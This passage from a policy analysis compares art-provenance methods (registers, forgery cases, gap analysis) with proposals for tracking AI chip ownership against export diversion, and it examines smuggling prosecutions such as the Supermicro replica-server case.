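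The main advantage would be that each resale left a record outside the companies involved. At present, an investigator tracing a server through three resellers may have to identify and question them one at a time. With notices, BIS could start with the last reported owner. It could also spot a supposed cloud provider that kept buying servers and never reported selling any, which might justify a visit.

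The threshold could leave large sales unreported. At the $50,000 a chip reported for one smuggled order, 100 accelerators cost $5 million, and a smuggler could divide a larger order into batches that stay under the threshold. CNAS's model of the shell-company route assumes that sellers move from 17 to 1,000 chips a month, so the smallest sellers would never have to report. The threshold could also be looser than it appears, because the proposal counts items under the export classification for computers and assemblies containing advanced chips. If a whole server counted as one item, 100 servers with 800 accelerators could change hands without a notice. A lower threshold would catch more of these sales but generate more forms.

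Notices would also leave out some of the changes in the specimen, whatever the threshold. The rental to the drug company would not require a notice because it changes neither the owner nor the location. A new operator taking over the Osaka data centre would not require one either, although the holder would have changed.

Software could flag a missing notice or an unusual buyer, but a person would still have to find out what had happened. CNAS found that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. CNAS's argument that the notices need no extra money is therefore more convincing for collecting the data than for acting on it.

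### How many chains would be complete

Even diligent companies lose documents, and small losses add up over several handovers. If companies record each handover with probability *p*, and one omission does not make another more likely, the probability that a chain of *n* handovers is complete is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(complete) = pⁿ

The specimen has five changes of holder. If companies record each with probability 0.95, the result is

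0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so about 77 per cent of chains are complete. At 0.90 per handover, the share falls to about 59 per cent. To get complete histories for 95 per cent of chips, companies would have to record about 99 per cent of handovers at every step. Ten handovers at 0.95 would leave only 60 per cent of chains complete.

Omissions are unlikely to be independent. One careless reseller may lose the paperwork for an entire shipment, and a chip that has passed through one poorly run company may be more likely to pass through another. If 5 per cent of entries are again missing at each of the five steps, the share of complete chains can range from 75 per cent, if no chip has more than one missing entry, to 95 per cent, if the same chips are missing all five. The figure of 77 per cent, which assumes independent omissions, is therefore close to the worst case.

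A distributor could keep perfect records for 95 per cent of its sales and deliberately leave out the ones that went to smugglers. A complete chain can also contain false entries. *Technology, trust, and provenance in art* (2026), by the law firm Withers, makes this point about blockchains, shared ledgers whose past entries are very hard to change. If someone enters a false owner, the ledger preserves the error. Withers thinks the method suits new works better than old ones, because the artist can vouch for the first entry. A chip's manufacturer can do the same, but cannot vouch for the entries that later owners make.

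### Checking the records against the stock

Companies can find some missing entries by counting what they have. For a company that starts with no stock, every accelerator it has received should be in one of three places in its accounts:

received = held + sold + scrapped

The number of units the company already had at the start of the period goes on the left-hand side. "Held" has to include units the company owns but has sent elsewhere, for instance to a repair depot or a rented data centre.

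Suppose a distributor has received 1,000 accelerators, sold 820 and scrapped 12. It should have 168 left. If an auditor finds only 136, 32 are missing, enough to fill four servers. The distributor may have failed to record a sale, or someone may have stolen the accelerators. The auditor can't tell which from the count, but knows that nobody recorded where the 32 accelerators went and can use the serial numbers to identify them.

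The auditor should compare serial numbers as well as totals. A warehouse that has lost 32 new accelerators and acquired 32 old ones will have the right number of boxes. Comparing companies' books can also reveal missing chips, even when the distributor's own accounts balance. If the distributor claims 820 sales but its customers recorded only 788 deliveries, the other 32 accelerators may have left the warehouse and never reached the named buyers.

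Regular counts could make chains much more complete. If they helped companies recover half of the missing entries in the earlier example, the probability of recording each handover would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and the share of five-step chains that are complete would rise from 77 to about 88 per cent. That assumes every company along the route counts its stock and lets someone compare the results. A shell company that buys 200 accelerators and closes a month later will do neither, and the seller's books will still balance because it did sell 200.

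## Registers and searches at the point of sale

A seller who helps divert an object can still keep tidy accounts, so buyers, insurers and police need a way to check the object without relying on the seller. In the art trade they use registers, which are searchable databases of either objects reported missing or all known objects and their current holders. Nearly all art registers list only missing objects. A register of AI chips could take either form, and the choice largely determines what a search can find.

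### How art registers work

The Art Loss Register (ALR) is a private company in London. Its founder, Julian Radcliffe, told Antiques and the Arts Weekly that Sotheby's, Christie's and Lloyd's of London were among its first shareholders in 1990. According to the ALR's *FAQs*, the database now holds over 700,000 items. Theft victims pay £15 to list an object and normally supply a police report number. The ALR also accepts entries from families looking for art lost under the Nazis, parties to an ownership dispute, and banks that have lent money against a painting.

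Customers cannot browse the database. Radcliffe explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Database is state of the (stolen) art* that thieves would be the most avid readers of an open list. Customers instead identify themselves, submit one object for the company's staff to look up, and sign a contract to cooperate if the object turns out to be stolen. A single search costs £85. British auction houses pay £3.66 per lot and usually submit only lots worth at least £1,500.

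The company told The Art Newspaper (1999) that auction houses send it their catalogues about a month before a sale. When its staff find a match, they alert the auction house and confirm that the object is still missing. The company also informs the police, puts the owner in touch with the current holder, and usually asks the holder to keep the object until the parties settle. It takes 5 per cent of whatever the owner gains, or 20 per cent if it handles the recovery itself.

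In July 1999 the staff noticed a child's pedal car in a Christie's catalogue in Melbourne. Austin had made many like it, but the owners in Surrey had photographed theirs a month before it was stolen, and the rust spots, scratches and number plate matched. The staff then searched the rest of the catalogue and found porcelain from a burglary in Oxford. The case led to the arrest of two antique dealers and the seizure of several hundred objects.

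INTERPOL's *Stolen Works of Art Database* is smaller, with almost 57,000 items. National police bureaus and a few partner organisations, such as UNESCO, supply the entries, and INTERPOL accepts only fully identifiable objects. Anyone can search it with INTERPOL's *ID-Art mobile app*. Radcliffe, who runs a competing service, objects that a thief can use the database to find out whether an item is safe to sell, and that nobody follows up a match.

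The German Lost Art Foundation runs a public database of property that people lost through Nazi persecution or the Second World War. Former owners and their heirs post search requests, and museums and other holders can report objects they suspect were lost this way (German Lost Art Foundation, *Lost Art Database*). According to the German parliament's research service, the database has 189,194 individually described objects and several million more in summary entries (*Polnische und deutsche Kulturgutverluste im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, 2026). The foundation checks that a claim is plausible but does not research the object's history, according to The Art Newspaper. A match is meant to start a negotiation. Germany's highest administrative court ruled that an entry can stay up after the object is found, until the parties agree on what should happen to it (Federal Administrative Court, *Continued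 publication of a search request in the Lost Art Internet Database*, 2015).

Published results are sparse. The ALR makes more than 400,000 checks a year and locates about 300 objects, or roughly one for every 1,300 checks. This is only a rough match rate, because some of the objects may have been found in other ways. Radcliffe also said he expected to recover about 400 stolen watches a year, which is hard to reconcile with 300 objects of all kinds unless the figures come from different years. INTERPOL reported that 15 registered objects were recovered in its app's first year. None of these figures measures how many stolen objects passed a search undetected.

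### What a clean search proves

A search without a match shows only that the searcher found no report of the object. The ALR acknowledges that no database of stolen art can be complete, and it presents its certificate as evidence that a buyer acted in good faith. The check on an auction lot normally covers only the ALR's own database, while for a certificate staff also consult other archives and may ask for documents. Jorgensen, in *How to Catch a Criminal in the 21st Century*, points out that a customs officer may search one database while the object is listed in another.

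The value of a clean result depends on how many stolen objects people report. If a share *b* of the objects on offer is stolen, and the register lists a share *r* of those and never misses a match, then

P(stolen | no match) = b(1 − r) / (1 − br)

Suppose 1 per cent of objects are stolen and the register lists 30 per cent of those. A clean search then lowers the probability that an object is stolen from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The register lists no antiquities fresh from the ground, so for them a search changes nothing. The ALR partly compensates by requiring antiquities to have some provenance from before 2000, but the result then depends on papers that a seller can forge.

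Reports can also arrive decades late. In 1999 a collector bought Andreas Achenbach's painting *Calabrian Coast* at a London auction. The Jewish dealer Max Stern had sold it in 1937, months before the Nazis forced him to give up his gallery. Stern's trustees did not list it on the Lost Art database until June 2016, so a search there before then would have found nothing. The collector learned of the entry when the painting went on show in Baden-Baden. He sued the trustees, and the Federal Court of Justice (2023) ruled against him, finding that the circumstances of the sale justified a presumption of loss through persecution. DW reported that the presiding judge acknowledged the painting would probably be hard to sell.

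### Missing chips or all chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported. BIS could turn these reports into a searchable list of missing chips, which would help with burglaries and warehouse losses. But exporters can report only the diversion they discover, and an owner who sold chips to a smuggler has no reason to tell them, so *r* could be close to zero for diverted chips.

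A register of all chips can expose a diversion even if the company responsible never reports it. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 64 accelerators and secretly sends them to Shenzhen, where an informant later copies down a serial number. A search of the list of missing chips finds no match. The full register lists the Malaysian company as the current holder, so BIS knows that the chip is in the wrong place and whom to question. If the company had recorded a sham sale to a shell company, the register would list the shell company as the holder, and BIS would have two firms to investigate.

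Someone still has to see the chip and look it up in the register. If no informant enters the Shenzhen data centre, the register will still list the chip as being in Malaysia. An inspector can also start from the register, choosing entries and asking the holders to produce the chips. For remote location checks, a register provides the expected location to compare with the result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining the two for this purpose.

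The art world has only partial registers. The ALR lets collectors list objects they still own, so that they hear if anyone tries to sell them. According to Jorgensen, Italy's art police keep a database of 8 million objects, of which an estimated 1.5 million are stolen. But Withers notes that artworks have no central record of title comparable to a land registry. Compiling one would mean finding privately held objects made over many centuries.

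Chips are far easier to list because so few companies make them. In a 2024 summary of its research, Convergence Analysis put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the market at over 95 per cent and concluded that registration at manufacture would need cooperation from only two or three American firms. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that these chips require, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats as the basis for tracking every new chip. Older chips are harder to list because their owners would have to register them. Manufacturers could still compare those registrations with the serial numbers they have issued and list the unclaimed chips. These would include scrapped chips and chips whose owners had neglected to register them, as well as smuggled ones.

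### Proposals and their costs

Proposals for a full register differ mainly in who would run it and what holders would have to declare. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) would have BIS keep a register of exported chips, with reports whenever an owner resold, lost or destroyed one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would build the record from export licences and let trusted companies skip the licence if they reported every resale or relocation. It would also require proof that discarded chips no longer work, so that owners could not report working chips as discarded and then secretly sell them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register that would include each chip's declared use as well as its ownership history.

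Building a register of AI chips looks technically manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers a register feasible in the near term. These ratings are more persuasive about building the database than about whether its entries would be true. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that inventory-management tools are not secure enough to verify where chips are, according to one of them cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Any register that relies on owners' declarations therefore needs inspections.

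CNAS worked out how many inspections this would take. Suppose there are 1 million controlled chips abroad and 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, have gone missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number of inspections *k* must satisfy

0.99ᵏ = 0.1

which gives about 229. Repeating the exercise every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. Owners could post the selected chips to a US commercial office at short notice, and staff would check their identities and look for tampering.

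CNAS estimated that a pilot could cost less than $1 million by using inspectors BIS already had. A full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, mostly for staff in 30 offices. These 2023 figures cover only government costs, and companies would also have to spend time on the reports. The sampling is better at revealing that diversion exists than at finding the people responsible. On average, 229 inspections would identify only two or three of the 10,000 missing chips, though each one identified would give BIS an owner to investigate.

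Even a modest programme could strain BIS. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes the agency as short of money and working with outdated technology in July 2026, and suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out some checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would encourage companies to vet their buyers. This would work poorly against a shell company that has already closed.

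Other objections concern surveillance. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to resist worldwide reporting as American overreach, and thought it would require a drastic expansion of the rules on foreign-made goods. Those rules already cover advanced computing chips worldwide, so the legal obstacle now looks smaller, but the diplomatic one remains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of which privacy interests a register might infringe, and says governments could limit it to certain chips or to large quantities. CNAS similarly suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection while such purchases remain a small part of the market, although smugglers could again split their orders to qualify.

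Keeping a chip register closed, like the ALR's database, could be another answer to the privacy objection. A buyer could enter one serial number and the seller's name and learn only whether they matched, without seeing the chip's earlier owners or the seller's other stock. A closed register would also prevent smugglers from browsing for the serial numbers of lawfully held chips to print on their own labels.

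A register of owners and addresses would still miss some violations. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. An end-user field would help only if the owner filled it in honestly.

### Where a search could be compulsory

Legislation quoted by Germany's Federal Court of Justice already requires businesses that sell cultural property to make a reasonable effort to check publicly accessible registers. If an object is proven or presumed to have been taken through Nazi persecution, the seller generally cannot limit the search to what is reasonable or economical.

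A similar rule for chips would be less effective. A thief usually has to sell a stolen painting to profit from it, and the best price comes from the open market, where buyers search the registers. The user of a diverted chip can profit by running it in a data centre and may never sell it on a lawful market. Checks on repairs and software could therefore matter more than checks on resale, because the user may need those services from the manufacturer.

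| Occasion | Who would search | How a smuggler could avoid the search |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Buyer, dealer or online marketplace | Sell to a buyer in China who does not ask |
| Warranty claim | Manufacturer or server maker | Give up the warranty |
| Repair | Authorised repairer | Use an independent repairer or keep spare chips |
| Software support | Manufacturer | Get updates from another customer |
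| Insurance or a loan | Insurer or lender | Go without, or find a local company that does not search |
| Customs | Border officer | Ship under a false description or with another server's label |

Failure rates give some idea of how much a search at repair could find. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy data-centre use. This is a rough figure, which CNAS reached by taking the rate implied by Nvidia's specification and multiplying it by five, based on the record of an older chip in a supercomputer. At 5 per cent a year, the share of chips that fail at least once in four years is

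1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

so about four fifths would never come in for repair. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would nevertheless have about 50 failures a year, and a single match could lead investigators to the rest of the shipment, as the pedal car did. The smuggler could avoid this by throwing the failed chips away. At $50,000 each, that would cost $2.5 million a year, on hardware worth $50 million.

A search tied to software support would be stronger than one at customs. The manufacturer could demand a signed attestation instead of a typed serial number, while a customs officer can usually check only the chassis label.

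Compulsory searches could also hurt honest buyers. If a distributor forgot to record a sale, its customer might lose warranty service for a server it bought legally. The Achenbach case shows why the register's operator needs a procedure for disputes. The court left the entry in place partly because the collector had sued the people who requested it, not the foundation responsible for keeping it online.

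### Shared ledgers

Some proposals would replace the central database with a blockchain, which many parties copy and extend together. Each new block of entries includes a hash of the block before it. If someone changes an old entry, that block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other parties can detect the change using their own copies.

The art trade tried this most visibly with non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain entries that each represent one item, often a digital artwork. Christie's sold one by the artist Beeple for $69.3 million in 2021. By the end of 2024, NFT trading had fallen to roughly its pre-boom level, according to a market report that Withers cites. Blockchain records of physical art face a different problem because collectors and galleries often prefer to keep prices and past owners private. Withers doubts that the technology alone will change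 this. The firm also points out that a permanent record is poorly suited to ownership disputes, because a court may decide that an earlier entry was wrong.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to put chip serial numbers on a blockchain for a global register. A blockchain could appeal to governments that do not want BIS to control the only copy, because no single country could quietly delete or rewrite an entry. It could also reject a sale by anyone who was not the chip's recorded owner, although an ordinary database can do the same. A blockchain would add little to a register that BIS ran alone.

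Neither system can detect a false transfer that both parties approve. A cloud company and its accomplice could sign an entry recording that 64 accelerators had moved to a data centre in Johor while a lorry took them to the airport. BIS would have to inspect the data centre to discover that the chips had never arrived.

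## False histories and staged evidence

A false entry in a custody record is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks like any other entry. Art forgers and dealers in looted antiquities have invented histories with names, dates and supporting papers, and museums and auction houses have accepted them. US prosecutors describe similar deceptions in the chip trade. Most of these deceptions got past at least one check, and the public record usually shows why the check failed.

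### Three false histories in art

Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, the English painter John Myatt made about 200 pictures in the styles of modern artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson. John Drewe sold many of them as originals, forging letters and receipts to give them ownership histories. He also posed as a scholar and donor to gain access to the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, where he planted forged papers among the real ones. These included doctored exhibition catalogues with photographs of Myatt's pictures. A researcher checking a painting for a buyer could ask the archive for a catalogue from the 1950s and find the painting in it.

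Anyone who consulted the file seemed to have made an independent check, since the museum had no stake in the sale and its staff had brought out the file. But Drewe had already put papers in it, and archives mainly guard against theft. Mary Lisa Palmer of the Giacometti Association in Paris refused to authenticate one supposed Giacometti despite its papers. The police later got much of their evidence from Drewe's former partner, who had found documents he left behind. A London court convicted Drewe in 1999 and sentenced him to six years in prison. Examining the pictures could have exposed the fraud much sooner, because Myatt often used household emulsion paint instead of artists' oils.

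The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York accepted a simpler forgery in 2017, when it paid a Paris dealer about $4 million for the gilded coffin of Nedjemankh, an Egyptian priest of the first century BC. The coffin came with a copy of an Egyptian export licence dated May 1971, when Egypt still allowed some antiquities to leave legally. The Manhattan District Attorney's office found that the licence was forged and that looters had taken the coffin from Egypt's Minya region in 2011. The licence had a stamp of the Arab Republic of Egypt, a name the country did not adopt until September 1971. The museum said it had been defrauded and gave up the coffin, which went back to Egypt in 2019.

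A licence is only as reliable as the issuing office's record of it. Here the comparison between the dealer's copy and Egypt's own files failed to stop the sale. A close reading of the stamp would also have exposed the forgery, because the country's name was wrong, but a more careful forger would have avoided that mistake.

The Gilgamesh Dream Tablet is a clay tablet from Iraq, about 3,500 years old, inscribed in cuneiform with part of the Epic of Gilgamesh. An American dealer bought it in London in 2003 and brought it into the United States without declaring it properly. In 2007 the dealer sold it with a letter giving it a false history, in which it had been in a box of miscellaneous bronze fragments sold at a San Francisco auction in 1981. Later sellers reused the story as the tablet passed through several countries. In 2014 the craft retailer Hobby Lobby bought it for about $1.67 million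 in a private sale through Christie's, for display at the Museum of the Bible in Washington.

The auction catalogue could not confirm the story and made it hard to disprove, because a catalogue probably would not list everything in a box of fragments. Checking the story required asking the auction house, or whoever had owned the box, whether it had contained a clay tablet. Federal prosecutors alleged that the dealer had warned Christie's that the history would not stand up to scrutiny at a public sale. Christie's denied knowing about the original fraud. A federal court ordered the tablet's forfeiture in July 2021, and the United States returned it to Iraq that September.

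### The Supermicro servers

In the largest of the recent chip prosecutions, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms the men's connection to the company and notes that Supermicro is not a defendant.

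*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He entered the plea on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt on those counts. The account below comes from the prosecutors' allegations.

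Reports disagree about some of the dates. Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) reported that the court, at a June hearing, postponed Liaw's trial until March 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) instead lists a court date for Liaw of 3 May 2027, so the trial may have moved again. It also dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea on the docket, and reports that the agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

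The alleged scheme depended on a pass-through buyer, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed the company's executives to order servers as if for their own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China without a licence.

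Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors also say that servers worth at least $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $400,000 a server, the price implied by the smuggler's order that CNAS cited, that would be nearly 1,300 servers in about three weeks.

The paperwork for these sales would have looked complete. It recorded each handover from the assembly plant through Taiwan to a named customer, and Company-1 and the defendants allegedly supplied false documents naming that customer as the end user. Nobody reported the final handover that followed.

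Company-1 was already Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to carry out an inspection in late 2024.

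A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. The compliance employee responsible for the audit was away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas instead, as the California broadcaster KION reported. He told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days.

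In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to check the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly put some of the same replicas back on display. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Gerut reports that during the inspection Sun allegedly gave a false first name, claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

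These checks failed for different reasons. The auditor in 2024 worked for the seller and was allegedly chosen by one of the conspirators. In August 2025, the person meant to inspect the servers saw only the conspirators' pictures of them. The BIS officer had no stake in the sale and visited the warehouse, but the suspects had prepared everything on display. If the stickers carried the numbers of the real servers, comparing them with Supermicro's invoices would have made the deception more convincing. An ordinary stock count would also have balanced.

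Other evidence was harder to stage. A replica that does not work cannot pass attestation. The landlord named on a lease could have said whether it was genuine. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 such servers would need roughly 21 megawatts, and a power company would know whether it supplied that much to the address. Company-1 could have said it had not yet installed the servers, but then it would have had to explain why it kept ordering more.

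The company's own reviews did not find the alleged scheme either. A 2024 review, which followed the resignation of the company's auditor, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of diversion. The alleged scheme was already under way by then, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). A later investigation, led by independent directors and completed in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. The second finding is compatible with the charges because the paperwork listed Company-1 as the customer.

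Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. BIS also accused the company of falsely stating on export declarations that it did not need a licence. None of its founders faced charges in that case.

### Front buyers and false descriptions

Smaller cases involved simpler deceptions. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people in November 2025 with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The listed buyer was Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that the company exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise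 supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

Prosecutors also charged a supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, and allege that he knew where the chips were going. If he did, his confirmation of the sale would have been worthless as evidence, and someone further up the supply chain would have had to ask why an estate agency wanted 400 data-centre chips. That question might have ended the scheme early. Bank records were another source of evidence outside the group's control. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which is hard to reconcile with a sale to a Florida company for its own use.

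In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu bought H100s and H200s through his company, Hao Global, and shipped them abroad under descriptions such as "adapter modules". The case covers $160 million of chips that he exported or tried to export, according to *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026). Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets. Its suppliers could have discovered this by asking how it would pay for and house so much hardware.

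*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, describes a related case. It alleges that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with ones bearing the name Sandkyan, apparently a company that does not exist. The export filings described the goods as adapters or controllers. Orders to the American logistics firm that handled the pallets typically gave only their number, weight and dimensions, so although the firm was independent of the buyers, it had no information that would let it notice a false description. The scheme was disrupted only when BIS received a tip and sent agents to a New Jersey warehouse, where they saw the relabelling.

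A document can also describe one leg of a journey accurately and still mislead about the whole journey. In a Los Angeles case that prosecutors brought in October 2026, the shipments had papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exporting the goods there did not require a licence at the time. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. A customs officer could have correctly confirmed that a crate had reached Kuala Lumpur, and the servers could still have gone on to China.

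False histories can begin before a chip is finished. US restrictions have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. US officials told researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies for the Ascend 910B.

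Nvidia creates the first record of its chips, and it knows exactly what it has designed and sold. A foundry knows less because it makes other companies' designs and depends on them to identify the final customer. Even perfect production records at TSMC could have listed the wrong company. The check on the customer's own customers failed, and BIS's 2025 rule for foundries is meant to address that weakness.

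### Independent confirmation

These cases support counting a document as evidence only if someone independent of the seller confirms it. Chip records need a stricter rule, under which the confirmation comes from someone who gains nothing from the transaction. In art fraud the dealer usually deceives the buyer, but in a chip diversion the buyer may be deceiving the seller, or employees of both companies may be deceiving a compliance department and a government.

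A check also has to rest on evidence that the people under suspicion could not alter. The Tate's archivists gained nothing from Drewe's sales, and the BIS officer gained nothing from Company-1's, but they relied on evidence that Drewe and Company-1 had been able to alter.

Several documents from the same source are worth little more than one. Suppose a share *d* of histories is false, a false history passes any one check with probability *f*, and a true history always passes. After *n* independent checks, the probability that a history is false is

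P(false | passed n checks) = dfⁿ / (dfⁿ + 1 − d)

If 10 per cent of histories are false and each check misses a fifth of them, a history that passes one check has about a 2.2 per cent chance of being false. Passing three independent checks lowers that chance to about 0.09 per cent. But if one forger has prepared the evidence for all three, a false history that passes the first check will also pass the others, and the chance stays at about 2.2 per cent.

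The Gilgamesh tablet's later sellers repeated the 1981 story, but this did not confirm it, because they all depended on one letter. Similarly, prosecutors trace Company-1's end-user documents, leases and warehouse photographs to the same group, although these might have looked like three kinds of evidence.

The alleged smugglers in the Houston investigation also took care to verify the goods. After BIS seized the chips in New Jersey, the intended recipients thought that an undercover agent had stolen them. One conspirator offered $1 million for their release but insisted on an inspection before paying. According to Fox, Yuan and others then arranged for six inspectors to look at the goods, at least four of them from Yuan's company.

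The table applies the rule to each case.

| Case | What people accepted | Confirmation that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Drewe | Catalogues and letters in museum archives | Another copy of the catalogue in a library Drewe had not used, or a paint analysis |
| Nedjemankh coffin | A copy of an export licence | Egypt's own record of licences issued in 1971 |
| Gilgamesh tablet | A letter about an old auction | The auction house's files, or the previous owner of the box |
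| Supermicro | End-user documents, leases and labelled boxes | The landlord or power company, or attestation by the accelerators |
| Tampa | Contracts and a false destination | The bank's record of who paid, or proof that the buyer had a data centre |
| Houston | Export declarations for adapters | A customs officer who opened a box and compared the contents with the supplier's invoice |
| TSMC and Huawei | The customer's account of who wanted the chips | The customer's buyers, or an earlier teardown of Huawei's product |

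The rule works best against forged documents with a known issuer. One enquiry to Egypt could have settled whether the coffin's licence was genuine, provided that the 1971 files survived and someone searched them properly. The rule is weaker where someone can tamper with the confirming record, as in Drewe's case. Comparing copies of the record helps, because a forger who has altered a catalogue in one library may not know where all the other copies are.

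The TSMC case is harder because a chip designer may have good commercial reasons to keep its customers secret, and a front company can name a second front company as its buyer. Asking Sophgo's supposed customer for confirmation might therefore have produced another false document. The die inside Huawei's accelerator was much better evidence, but TechInsights could examine it only after Huawei had the chips.

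The Los Angeles case also shows that a confirmation covers only one claim at one time. A landlord who confirms a lease in May does not know whether the tenant will send the servers away in June. A custody record should therefore show who confirmed each handover, when, and what they examined. For the December visit, "Officer read labels on boxed servers and did not switch them on", if that is what happened, would be a much more useful entry for a later investigator than "Inspected by BIS".

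Museums that applied the rule strictly would also reject many true histories. A family may have owned a vase since 1950 and have only a grandmother's letter to prove it, because the dealer died and his shop closed decades ago. This is less of a problem for chips. The oldest accelerators under the October 2022 controls date from 2020, so most of the suppliers, landlords, banks and carriers involved are still in business. But some of their records may soon be discarded, because the five-year retention period for the first exports under those controls can end in late 2027.

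## Gaps in the record and what they prove

Few old paintings have a complete provenance, because owners die, dealers go out of business, and families throw away letters. A provenance gap is a period with no reliable record of who owned or held an object. Researchers judge whether a gap suggests theft by looking at when it falls, where the object probably was at the time, and whether anything else about its history is odd. Lawful owners of AI accelerators lose records too, so anyone tracing a diverted chip has to make similar judgements.

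### How researchers read a gap

The most important years in a European artwork's ownership record are 1933 to 1945, from the Nazis' rise to power until the end of the war. American museums concentrate on works made before 1946 that they acquired after 1932 and that may have been in continental Europe between those years. If a Viennese collector's painting has no known owner between 1937 and 1946, a museum should investigate. A gap of the same length in the 1890s has little bearing on whether the Nazis took the painting.

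The Washington Principles, which governments endorsed at a 1998 conference on Nazi-confiscated art, say that people judging a claim should allow for unavoidable gaps in the record. This mainly helps claimants, since families that fled in 1938 rarely took their receipts. A record without a gap can still describe a loss through persecution. The history of Achenbach's *Calabrian Coast* shows that Max Stern sold it in 1937, but a German court objected to the circumstances of the sale.

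The usual threshold for antiquities is 1970, when UNESCO adopted its convention against the illicit trade in cultural property. Many museums now want evidence that an antiquity left its country of origin by then, or left legally afterwards. The date is a practical compromise. Several countries had claimed buried antiquities as state property long before 1970, so a vase with papers from 1968 may still be stolen. Another vase may have no papers from before 1985 because it spent sixty years in somebody's cabinet.

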